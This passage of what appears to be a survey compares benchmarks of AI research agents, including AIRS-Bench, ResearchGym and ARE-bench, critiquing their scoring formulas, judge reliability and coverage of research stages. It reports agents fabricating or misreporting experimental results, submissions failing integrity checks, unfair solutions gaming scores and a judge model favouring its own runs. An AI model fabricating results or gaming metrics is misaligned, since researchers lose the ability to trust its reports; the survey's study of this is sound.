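| IdeaBench | Abstracts that the target paper cites | The target's abstract | Method ideation, with a question that the abstracts strongly suggest |
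| AI Idea Bench 2025 | A topic and five inspiring papers | The target's motivation and plan; other papers | Some framing, method ideation and experiment design |
| ResearchBench | The question, a survey and candidate papers | The target's inspirations and hypothesis | Method ideation |

Comparing a proposal with one published paper penalises good alternatives, as EXP-Bench's design score does. Suppose a model received five papers on noisy sound recordings and the topic "recognising birds in bad weather". If it proposed testing whether wet microphones distort the calls, it would score badly against the published paper, even though the question is good. The model also gets a large hint, because someone who knows the answer has picked five useful papers out of thousands.

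LiveIdeaBench avoids both problems by giving the model a single keyword, which leaves the choice of question almost completely open. According to *SciAtlas* (2026), three models drawn at random from a panel of ten then rate each idea's originality, feasibility and clarity. The score therefore depends on the judges' opinions, as in MLR-Bench.

### Do high ratings predict good research?

LLM judges seem to avoid calling ideas unoriginal. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested several models on ideas supplied with related work. The models mostly chose the third and fourth novelty categories and were strongly biased against "not novel". MLR-Bench's idea scores fit this pattern, since all six models averaged between 6.66 and 7.62 for novelty. *LigBench* (2026) tries to anchor the ratings by having a model compare each idea with similar papers whose scores are known.

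Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, checked ratings against what researchers went on to publish. Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For 100 of them it could retrieve papers from before June 2023, and for the other 100 it had only the name of the topic. A program then looked for similar work among 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. Each of these papers has an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × scaled citations + 0.4 × (1 if it appeared at a top conference, otherwise 0)

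An idea receives the score of its highest-impact match, or zero if nothing is similar enough. Separately, another model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas.

The judge's overall quality scores did not differ significantly between ideas written with retrieval (7.44) and without it (7.40). But 81% of the retrieval ideas matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of the others, and the retrieval ideas' average impact score was 2.5 times as high. Among the retrieval ideas, those that the judge rated as more novel tended to have lower impact scores, with a correlation of −0.29. For the 100 ideas written without retrieval, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

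Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new, and some of the examples support this. The judge gave 8.0 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, which was too broad to match any paper. It gave 7.33 to a specific proposal for making image generators more efficient, which closely anticipated a published method.

But the measure would probably produce a negative correlation even with a perfect judge. A novel idea differs from existing work, while HindSight scores ideas higher for resembling what other people soon published. An original idea that nobody pursued gets zero. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and accepts it in exchange for an objective measure. The bias is acceptable for testing whether a model can anticipate trends, but not for showing that a judge is wrong about novelty.

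"Impact" is also a loose description of the score. The median idea written with retrieval scored 0.403, almost exactly what a paper gets for appearing at a top conference with a scaled citation count near zero. Llama's training data also ran until December 2023, six months into the period whose papers it was supposed to anticipate. Jiang describes those months as a safety margin, but they are a risk because the model may have seen some of those papers.

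The −0.29 correlation is modest and comes from one group of 100 ideas, with one judge and a debatable measure of success, so it doesn't establish that novel-sounding ideas are worse. But together with the −0.06 correlation between innovativeness and effectiveness on MLRC-Bench, it means nobody should treat an LLM's novelty rating as a forecast of how a project will turn out.

Human ratings have a related weakness. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a study with more than 100 language-processing researchers. According to Jiang's summary, the reviewers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel but less feasible than experts' ideas, and often disagreed about novelty. Si's group later found that the AI ideas lost their ratings advantage once people carried them out. Kong and colleagues also warn that generated ideas can look promising but weaken when implemented.

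MLR-Bench contains a rough version of the same comparison, because three models were graded both on their ideas and on their finished papers.

| Model | Novelty, idea → paper | Significance, idea → paper | Overall, idea → paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.49 → 6.90 | 8.66 → 5.05 | 8.11 → 3.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.30 → 6.75 | 8.58 → 4.55 | 8.08 → 3.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.39 → 7.10 | 8.69 → 5.50 | 7.96 → 4.70 |

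Novelty barely changes, while significance falls by more than three points. The exact sizes of these changes don't mean much, because the two sets of scores cover different numbers of tasks and use different rubrics. The fall in significance also can't be blamed on the ideas alone. Claude Code ran the experiments for all three models and often invented the results, so even a good idea would have scored badly.

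## AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym: claims to cover the whole research cycle

MLR-Bench and ResearchArena let agents choose more of their own project, but their scores depend on reviewers who often disagree. Two suites from February 2026 grade agents by measured results instead. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the "full research lifecycle", and *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of "end-to-end research". But in both suites, agents start work after people have chosen the question and the measure of success.

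### AIRS-Bench: 20 published results to beat

Lupidi and colleagues took the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks from 17 machine learning papers. Each task consists of a problem, a dataset, a metric and the best published value of that metric. The agent doesn't see the published value. It has 24 hours, one GPU and no starter program.

In one task, the agent must build a model that solves short arithmetic word problems, such as how many bananas are in each group if Philip sorts 290 bananas into two groups. The agent receives training problems with answers, 300 test problems without answers, and the script that will calculate the model's accuracy. It has to choose a model, write the training code, check the model's results on held-out data, and submit a file of 300 answers.

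In this way, the suite covers idea generation, experiment analysis and iterative refinement, as Lupidi and colleagues say. But the agent's ideas are only about getting more answers right. The agent doesn't decide whether arithmetic problems are worth studying, or whether a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason should count as successful.

The AIRS-Bench paper divides the scientific method into hypothesis generation, implementation, experimentation and analysis when it compares benchmarks. It credits both AIRS-Bench and MLE-bench with covering all four, and neither provides baseline code, which undercuts the paper's statement that AIRS-Bench "uniquely assesses" the end-to-end workflow. One of the two AIRS-Bench scaffolds also includes the prompt "You are a Kaggle grandmaster attending a competition." The main differences are that AIRS-Bench takes its tasks from research papers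 and compares agents with the best published result instead of a Kaggle leaderboard.

Other papers have repeated the claim that AIRS-Bench covers the whole research lifecycle. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses almost the same words as Lupidi and colleagues, and *SciDER* (2026) describes the benchmark as covering the "complete research lifecycle".

### A score based on remaining error

AIRS-Bench puts its different metrics on one scale with this formula:

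score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published best) − φ(worst))

where φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − best possible value|

"Worst" is the lowest result any tested agent got on the task. The logarithm gives equal credit for equal proportional cuts in error, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. A failed run scores 0.

For example, the best published accuracy on a task about whether one sentence follows from another is 90.5%. If the worst agent got 50%, the scores would be:

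| Accuracy | Share of the gap closed | AIRS-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 90.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 93.1% | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| 100% | 1.23 | Infinite |

A score of 0.40 on this task would mean about 74% accuracy, which is well over 40% of the way from the worst result to the published one. The scale also depends on which agents took part, because adding a very weak agent can lower the zero point and so raise the score of every other agent still below the published result.

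### What it took to beat the published results

Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold, at least ten times on each task. The best agent, built on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had an average score of 0.402. Over 40% of all submissions were invalid. On four of the 20 tasks, agents beat the published result in at least one run.

The agents that beat the published results used familiar techniques. On the sentence task, the agent combined two existing language models and reached 93.1%, while the published result of 90.5% came from fine-tuning one model. On a task about forecasting demand for shared rides, an agent trained a standard network on the task's own data and beat a general forecasting model that had never trained on that data. These are useful engineering results, but the comparison with "human state of the art" makes them sound more like discoveries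 than they are. As its title suggests, *Curing the SICK and other NLI maladies*, the source of the 90.5% result, was concerned with problems in the SICK dataset and the task, whereas the agent only had to beat the paper's score.

Some low scores may also be poor measures of research ability. The best published score on the arithmetic task, 94.2%, came from prompting GPT-4. The agents' average score on this task was 0.01. They had a local store of much older and smaller models, although they could download others.

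Later systems have done much better. *SciDER* reports an average score of 0.780 with Claude Sonnet 4. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports beating the published result in every run on at least three tasks, including a code-writing task where the original agents scored almost zero. On one of these tasks, a run got every answer right, which made its score infinite. *AIRA_2* notes that infinite scores usually come from unfair solutions.

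### ResearchGym: a paper with its method removed

ResearchGym has five tasks, each based on a paper that a leading 2025 conference selected for special recognition. Garikaparthi and colleagues used a language model to narrow 1,387 papers to 90, then picked five by hand. The tasks have 39 sub-tasks in total, most of which test a method on a different dataset or in a different setting.

For each paper, Garikaparthi and colleagues kept the datasets, the evaluation scripts and working code for earlier methods, which serve as baselines, but removed the paper's own method. The agent receives a description of the research goal, the baselines' scores, and a results table with an empty row for its own method. To check that the remaining materials were sufficient, the researchers put each paper's method back and got close to the published results. They also blocked 160 web addresses where an agent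 might have found the answer.

The instructions tell the agent to survey the literature, propose a novel method, explain why it should work and then test it. The agent can run the grading script any number of times. After a bad result, it can fix the code, adjust the method or try another idea. The main runs had limits of 12 hours and $10 in model costs.

ResearchGym reports three measures:

- The agent's score divided by the score of the withheld human method.
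- The share of sub-tasks with valid results.
- The share of runs that beat the strongest baseline on the main sub-task.

Dividing the agent's score by the human method's can make a result below the baseline look close to the human one. In the continual learning task (learning new categories without forgetting old ones), the best GPT-5 run reached 80.4% accuracy and the human method 88.0%, a ratio of 0.91. But the strongest baseline, whose code the agent already had, reached 86.8%. On MLRC-Bench's scale, where the baseline scores 0 and the human method 100, the agent would score about −500.

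### The run that beat a human method

One GPT-5 run did better than the human solution on a task from an ICML 2025 Spotlight paper. The agent has to find a better way to identify which parts of a time series, such as a recording from a wearable motion sensor, led a program to classify it as it did.

The measure, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), is how much the program's prediction changes when the parts an explanation ranks highest are replaced with average values or zeros. A larger change means a better explanation.

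| Method | CPD, average values | CPD, zeros | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 | 0.511 |
| Withheld human method | 0.463 | 0.602 | 0.533 |
| Agent | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.557 |

The agent beat the baseline on the mean of the two scores but did worse than the baseline on the second score. It also completed only one of the task's seven sub-tasks.

The agent still had a real idea, which was to explain why the program ranked one class above the runner-up rather than why it scored that class highly. The agent then smoothed the results over time and discarded negative contributions. Garikaparthi and colleagues found related work from 2022 and two similar methods from late 2025, but no earlier use of this exact combination. The agent hadn't searched the web during the run.

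ResearchGym credits the agent's success partly to disciplined, step-by-step improvement, but the recorded scores look less orderly. The first CPD score fell from 0.231 after five hours to 0.054 after seven and a half, and was still only 0.126 an hour before the end. One run isn't enough to tell whether the agent learned from its failures or got lucky with a late change.

### How unreliable the agents were

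That was the only one of the 15 main runs to beat the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested four variations, with one run per task, bringing the total to 35 runs. One variation gave GPT-5 a short description of the human method, and another gave it a tool for running experiments in parallel. The other two used commercial coding agents with twice the time and budget.

| Agent | Average ratio to the human method | Sub-tasks completed |
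|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, main runs | 0.39 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 with a hint | 0.53 | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 with parallel jobs | 0.13 | 11.2% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.5) | 0.24 | 43.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 0.62 | 62.6% |

All of these models are now out of date. The results vary widely around the averages. Taking the best of three GPT-5 runs on each task nearly doubles the average ratio, to 0.76. Resuming the best runs with another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the results.

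Many failures were in execution. One agent saw that a training log had stopped changing, decided that the output was probably delayed, and kept waiting for a program that had crashed. By the end, the log had been frozen for more than nine hours. In a reinforcement-learning task, another agent received a correct description of the human method, which used a model to generate extra training data. The agent understood the plan, but its generator never produced any data, and it earned an average reward of 71, compared with 4,102 for the human method.

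Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude from the runs with hints that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas. But in their appendix, they name ideation as the main obstacle in continual learning, where more than 20 runs all used variations of one approach. Agents rarely searched the literature for alternatives, despite the instructions. The main obstacle probably differs from task to task. The higher average with hints suggests that better ideas helped somewhat, although a single run per task is weak evidence.

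### Removing code and removing the specification

The arithmetic task and the time-series task have the following coding.

| Stage | AIRS-Bench, in the arithmetic task | ResearchGym, in the time-series task |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Supplied: accuracy on 300 problems | Supplied, including a measure that the paper introduced |
| Literature review | – | Exercised: the instructions ask for a survey |
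| Method ideation | Exercised | Exercised: the human method is withheld |
| Experiment design | Partly supplied, partly exercised: the agent plans its own validation | Mostly supplied, partly exercised: the agent picks which variants to try |
| Implementation | Exercised, from nothing | Exercised, from working baselines |
| Execution | Exercised | Exercised |
| Analysis | Exercised | Exercised |
| Reporting | – | – |

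The AIRS-Bench column matches the one for MLE-bench. Leaving out the baseline code makes the task harder, but most of the added work is implementation. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of these benchmarks, also notes that the demands on an agent depend on whether it starts from a template, a runnable baseline or only data. None of these starting points requires the agent to work out the question.

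The time-series paper points out that existing measures let positive and negative contributions cancel out, so a good explanation could get a bad score. It proposes a new measure, CPD, to fix this, as well as a new method. ResearchGym withholds the method but gives the agent the diagnosis and CPD, which the task description labels "Proposed". If this specification were removed, the agent would have to find the flaw and devise a measure itself.

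| What a designer could remove from the time-series task | What the agent would then have to do | Stage that gains most |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline code | Write the earlier methods from scratch | Implementation |
| The new method | Find a better way to explain predictions | Method ideation |
| CPD and the criticism of older measures | Notice that the measures are faulty and decide what a good explanation is | Problem framing |
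| The whole research goal | Find something about time-series programs worth investigating | Problem selection |

AIRS-Bench makes the first kind of removal and ResearchGym the second. The amount of code an agent starts with doesn't determine how much of the research question it has to frame. A benchmark could give the agent an empty folder and still make every important decision about the question. An agent with complete, working code would have a lot of framing to do if its only instruction was to find out whether the explanations could be trusted.

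### What repeated cycles add

Garikaparthi and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations test only parts of the research process. Benchmarks for generating ideas don't require carrying them out, while replication and engineering benchmarks leave little room for new ideas. In ResearchGym, an agent has to propose a method, test it and respond to the evidence, and a program grades the result.

The coding supports much of this argument, since ResearchGym tests both method ideation and execution, over many hours and in real research code. Because it uses recent papers, a model is also less likely to have seen the answer in training. The advance over MLRC-Bench is smaller, since agents there can also revise a method after testing it, as Garikaparthi and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison. The clearest addition in the coding is literature review, which the agents mostly neglected.

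The cycle also covers less than it would in a human project, because results can change the agent's method but not its question. The successful agent raised its CPD partly by discarding negative contributions, which Garikaparthi and colleagues say directly optimises the measure. A human researcher who saw this might ask whether CPD rewards better explanations or just that kind of filtering, and might redesign the measure, but an agent in ResearchGym would get no credit for doing so.

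## ARE-bench: requests taken from researchers' own projects

ARE-bench, which Lin and colleagues released in November 2026, tests agents on the small jobs that researchers give them in projects already under way, such as fixing a script that crashed or adding a table to a draft. Its 75 tasks come from recorded sessions in which recruited researchers worked with agents on their own projects. ResearchGym instead gives an agent a whole project to carry out from a prepared starting point.

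### From a recorded session to a task

To make a task, Lin and colleagues pick one request in a session and cut the session there. The agent under test receives that request, a summary of the earlier decisions that still apply, and the project's files as they stood at that moment.

Lin and colleagues restore the files by replaying the recorded changes up to the cut, without tidying them up afterwards. The folder may therefore contain failed attempts, outdated drafts and files with misleading names. It holds 41 files on average, and in 65.3% of tasks an agent wrote some of them earlier in the session. The summary condenses an average of 36 messages from the researcher and keeps about ten requests that still apply. It leaves out anything the original agent had planned but not yet done, because those plans could reveal the solution.

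A hidden checklist then defines success. Some items come from the wording of the request. Others are requirements that the researcher never stated but that a competent colleague could infer from the files and the history. The researcher's later complaints can reveal such requirements, but Lin and colleagues drop personal preferences and anything the agent could not have inferred at the cut. The items describe outcomes, not methods, so an agent can pass with an unusual but valid solution, which EXP-Bench's design score doesn't allow for.

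The 75 checklists have 1,173 pass-or-fail items, an average of 15.6 per task. Lin and colleagues test each checklist on an empty submission, which should score close to zero, and on a fabricated one that only looks complete, which should score clearly below real attempts. The task's author also reviews every item that a trial agent failed, to confirm that the agent was at fault.

### One repair and its 20 checks

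One task comes from a researcher who was reproducing CylindFormer, a published method that works out a camera's position by matching photographs to a three-dimensional scene. The official code repository contained only a README file, so the researcher and an agent had written the program from the paper. Training had started, but one part of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) stayed at zero, and each step took about 28 seconds. The researcher asked the agent to fix the training and continue it without departing from the paper's method.

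Only two of the 20 checklist items come from explicit instructions, and both concern what the agent must hand over. The other 18 are based on the paper, the earlier conversation or normal research practice. For example, the agent must make training faster without skipping part of the calculation, and its report must not present a working training run as a full reproduction of the paper.

The repair that passed only 16 items squared a distance in the loss but kept the paper's thresholds. In the paper, a mismatched pair counts as far enough apart at a distance of 1.4, but with squaring it counts at √1.4 ≈ 1.18, so the model learns something slightly different. Two parts of the loss share this code, so the agent loses two items for one mistake. Lin and colleagues didn't measure whether the altered method locates the camera less accurately.

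### When 14 out of 15 is a failure

ARE-bench's main measure is a strict success rate, the percentage of tasks on which an agent passes every item. An agent that passes 14 of 15 items fails the task. A second measure gives partial credit, under which the same agent would get 93.3% for the task. Each agent attempts every task three times, and the results are averages.

| Model | Strict success rate | Average share of items passed |
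|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 66.2% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.9% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.6% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.8% | 85.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 86.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 28.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.8% | 79.7% |

GPT-6.1-Sol used the Codex scaffold and the other models used Claude Code, so its lead may partly reflect the scaffold.

A strict measure suits this work because a researcher who doesn't notice one wrong formula could waste weeks of training. But the measure treats small and serious faults alike, and 47 of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed attempts missed only one or two items. The model's failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. If it passed each item independently 92.7% of the time, it would complete a 15.6-item checklist only about 31% of the time. Its actual rate is more than double that, so it must get many tasks entirely right and fail several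 items on some of the others.

An LLM judge, GLM-5.3, decides almost all the items. To test whether the choice of judge matters, Lin and colleagues had a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model judge the same 9,874 items. The two agreed on 92.8% of them. The 715 disagreements were spread over 657 submissions, or about one per submission, and one item can turn a success into a failure. The DeepSeek judge was stricter in 648 of the disagreements, so strict success rates could differ noticeably between the two. The ranking of the tested models is more stable, with GPT-6.1-Sol passing the largest share of items under all three judges on the 20 tasks used for the comparison.

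*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when three LLM judges scored nine models on requests from real scientists. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the strictest rated 22.2% of the runs fully successful and the most lenient rated 48.9%. The strictest judge was also one of the tested models, and it favoured its own runs by 0.83 points on a ten-point scale. K-Bench's judges rate broad qualities such as scientific accuracy, which leaves more room for disagreement than ARE-bench's specific checks. Still, neither benchmark has compared its judges' ratings with independent human ratings, so ARE-bench's ranking deserves more trust than the figure of 66.2%.

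### Scores for each stage

Every checklist item belongs to one of ARE-bench's seven stages. An agent passes a stage of a task if it passes all the task's items for that stage, and a task counts only towards stages it has items for. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the other columns.

| Stage | Items | Tasks | Average strict success, seven models | Implied pass rate per item |
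|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 111 | 26 | 77.7% | 94% |
| Design | 268 | 41 | 59.5% | 92% |
| Data and environment | 45 | 20 | 86.4% | 94% |
| Code | 217 | 32 | 71.3% | 95% |
| Execution | 173 | 33 | 57.4% | 90% |
| Analysis | 92 | 34 | 71.2% | 88% |
| Writing | 267 | 31 | 61.9% | 95% |

Lin and colleagues report that Design and Execution are among the three hardest stages for every model. They suggest that these stages are harder because an agent must judge whether an experiment can answer the question, whereas it can easily tell whether software installs or code runs. In one failed design task, GLM-5.3-Flash planned a comparison between versions of a method and recorded how much compute each would need. But it didn't require them to use equal amounts, so one version might have won only because it used more.

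A stage's strict score also depends on the length of its checklist. An agent has to pass about 6.5 items per task for Design but only about 2.3 for Data and environment. The last column shows the pass rate per item that would produce each stage's average score if the items in a stage were equally hard and independent. By this measure, most of the difference between Design and the Data and environment stage disappears, and Analysis becomes the hardest stage. The assumption is unrealistic because failures cluster, so the column doesn't give the true order of difficulty. But it suggests that long checklists account for much of the low scores in Design and Writing. Execution looks hard on both measures.

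Only eight of the 75 tasks use a GPU, so the Execution score says little about managing large training runs.

### Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max change places

A model's overall rank can be a poor guide to its rank at a particular stage.

| Model | Overall | Survey | Design | Data and environment | Code | Execution | Analysis | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 6th | 6th | 6th | 3rd | 3rd | 6th | 5th | 7th |
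| Qwen3.8-Max | 4th | 4th | 4th | 6th | 5th | 5th | 6th | 2nd |

Kimi-K3 scores higher than Qwen3.8-Max on code, 74.0% to 67.7%, but much lower in Writing, 47.3% to 67.7%. This reversal is a good reason not to treat a score on PaperBench Code-Dev, which covers only implementation, as a measure of general research ability.

The exact ranks could easily change because each stage has so few tasks. Kimi-K3 is third in Code because it passed two more of 96 attempts than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Qwen3.8-Max is second in Writing because it passed three more of 93 attempts than Claude Opus 5.5. The 19-attempt difference between Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max in Writing is more convincing, although that stage has only 31 tasks.

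### Requirements from the project's history

Lin and colleagues also tested how much the project's context affects the scores. They first scored three models' submissions on only the checklist items that follow from the request or from general professional standards. They then added the items that depend on earlier decisions or on the project's files. The full checklist also includes a few items that were identified when the researcher later asked for changes.

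| Model | Request and general standards | With history and files added | Full checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

More than half of Kimi-K3's failures (93 of 162) were submissions that met the requirements in the latest message but broke at least one from the history or files. A researcher who checked the submissions only against that message would have accepted all 93.

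Adding items to a checklist can never raise a strict score, so the size of the drop doesn't show that agents handle context worse than anything else. The differences between models are more informative, because all three were graded on the same extra items. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 are 0.4 points apart on the short checklist and 11.6 points apart on the full one. But Lin and colleagues chose these three models because their first scores were close. The example therefore shows that a short checklist can hide differences between models, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

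An agent can also notice a requirement in the files and still break it. In one attempt at the CylindFormer repair, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a component named KPConv, after a technique that combines information from neighbouring points, but the code processed each point separately. The agent may have missed what the paper required, or it may have found the real technique too hard to program. Rerunning the agents with every requirement from the files stated in the request would help show which explanation is right. If the scores barely rose, the problem would be a lack of technical skill more than a lack of attention to context.

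### What the requirement list says about questions

An appendix to the ARE-bench paper lists the 150 kinds of request that the checklists cover. Ten come under "problem definition", including proposing and assessing candidate questions, formulating hypotheses and identifying assumptions. Revising research questions is listed under literature review. Each kind has at least one checklist item, so ARE-bench, unlike MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench, scores some problem framing directly.

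None of the 150 involves choosing which question to pursue. If the bird researcher asked an agent for faults in her program that might be worth studying, a checklist could test whether the faults were real and whether she had the means to study them, but she would still be the one to decide that rain mattered most. Lin and colleagues give item counts only for whole stages, so it's unclear how many of the 111 Survey items involve even listing candidate questions.

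The table codes the CylindFormer repair and the suite as a whole.

| Stage | CylindFormer repair | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Mostly supplied; some items score candidate questions |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Mostly supplied, partly scored |
| Literature review | Supplied: the paper is in the folder | Scored in some tasks |
| Method ideation | Supplied: the paper's method | Scored in some tasks, under Code |
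| Experiment design | Mostly supplied, partly scored: the agent sets up its own validation | Scored in many tasks |
| Implementation | Scored | Scored in many tasks |
| Execution | Scored | Scored in many tasks |
| Analysis | Scored, through the accuracy measures and the limits on what the report may claim | Scored in many tasks |
| Reporting | Scored | Scored in many tasks |

No task tests everything in the right-hand column, because each is a single step with two or three files or documents to deliver.

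### Why a request usually comes with a question

People who ask an agent for help with a project have usually decided what the project is about. Even a Survey-stage task typically starts with reading notes and a candidate question, and a Design-stage task starts with a problem statement.

The way Lin and colleagues select requests makes this more likely. They usually look near the middle of a session, partly because a small trial suggested those requests are harder. GLM-5.3 passed 91.6% of the items on ten tasks from around the midpoint, compared with 95.9% on ten earlier tasks and 97.7% on ten later ones. By the middle of a session, a researcher has probably settled on a question. Lin and colleagues also require a goal they can recover from the record and an outcome they can check. "What should I work on next?" would be hard to include, since it might take years to find out whether the answer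 was good.

Requests for ideas also seem rare, at least in literature tools. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed queries to two such tools from 2025. Problem solving and ideation made up 1.7% of queries to one tool and 1.1% to the other, while 5.2% and 2.3% concerned gaps or limitations in existing research. People go to these tools to find and summarise papers, so they may ask for ideas elsewhere.

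The mix of requests depends heavily on whose sessions a benchmark uses. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) compared software engineers' sessions with three public collections in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* and found clearly different mixes in each. They conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone and that benchmark developers should name the users their benchmark represents. ARE-bench represents the researchers who supplied its sessions, and another group might ask for more help with choosing questions. But collecting more sessions might not be enough, because Slinko and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to check an agent's planning automatically.

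Session logs record only the work that people hand over. A researcher who chooses her own problems never asks an agent to do it, so a benchmark built from her requests will leave that stage out, however important it was to the project. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) starts earlier, with a vague inspiration that the system has to turn into a research proposal. Skill at later stages may not carry over to choosing questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that in political economy the newest models design better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly fail to pick better questions. If the same is true in machine learning, an agent could do very well on ARE-bench's Design items and still need a person to tell it what to study.

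## Evaluations that leave more of the project open

ARE-bench tests single requests within projects that researchers have already planned. Five other evaluations from the second half of 2026 start earlier in the research process. In all five, people choose the problem and the agent has to find a method. Some also leave the agent to work out how to judge its progress.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

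Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main research questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS and not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

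The first question is whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The second concerns TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ too much from the examples they are given, and the agent had to design a detector that flags when this happens.

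Both briefs frame much of the research problem for the agent. The TabPFN brief explains that existing detectors also react to harmless changes, such as a change of scale, and that a useful detector should react only when accuracy drops. It also lists features of the models that a detector could exploit. The agent still had to choose the method, the data and the experiments, and decide which conclusions the results supported.

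The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for renting GPUs, and open internet access.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected outside reviews by email and produced formatted papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing during the TabPFN run, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The only technical obstacle that needed a person was a bug in OpenClaw. This surprised many of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Nine of those surveyed had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

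The reviewers still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1.

In the personality project, the agent chose five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. But it had trained the models on text typical of those traits, so a higher count might show only that a model had learned the vocabulary. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called the measure potentially circular. In the agent's own results, changing the parameters also worked no better than an existing technique that steers a model's internal activity.

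In the TabPFN project, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed that those signals fail but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The agent recommended a different detector, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, that detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and only 0.60 on real ones.

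### What the agents did when their ideas failed

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents did worse once problems arose with those hypotheses.

The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours it had some positive results from the first, so it stopped exploring and ignored the other two. It had aimed to show that training a trait also changes untrained behaviour, but it dropped that claim after an early test found no such effect. A researcher might have asked whether the test was too weak. Africa thought the agent failed to produce harmful behaviour in its models largely because its training sets were small and hand-made. The agent repeated its negative finding on larger models instead of building better training sets.

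The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed its goal from building a detector to arguing that none could exist. This was a poor way to reframe the project, because a handful of failed attempts can't establish that every other attempt would fail. The agent should have redesigned the tests or looked for a different kind of signal.

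The agents could request reviews from other AI systems, and in fifteen rounds of revision their review tool never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the same objections that the human reviewers raised, such as the hand-picked traits. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

The instructions may have contributed to the problem. They required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that a project had failed, so a paper about negative results was a natural way to finish. The agents could have started again by giving the question to a subagent with no information about the earlier attempts, but they rarely did.

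Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a scaffold from the model's developer. This agent improved on the earlier one by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small, and it again made no new contribution. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. The failures therefore don't seem specific to one model or scaffold, although two research questions are too few to show how common they are.

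The agents at least reported their results honestly, unlike those in MLR-Bench, which often invented data. In five cases a subagent made up or misreported a result, but the main agent caught each error before the final draft.

### Fifteen directions from scientists

Lee and colleagues tested more agents on more problems in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists supplied the 15 follow-up directions, and nine agents attempted each one, producing 135 papers. An agent receives the direction, the conditions for success, the original paper with its code and data, and a list of what it must keep fixed. It has no time limit, and the researchers restart it up to five times if it stops before its work is complete.

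Each submission has to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity**: the paper makes no false or unverifiable claims, and its numbers match the logs.
- **Completeness**: the paper and code include everything the task asks for.
- **Sufficiency**: the work meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

None of the 135 submissions met all three, and 114 failed the integrity check. The 21 that passed it came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15 submissions), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). The other six agents failed it every time, although the instructions stated the rules.

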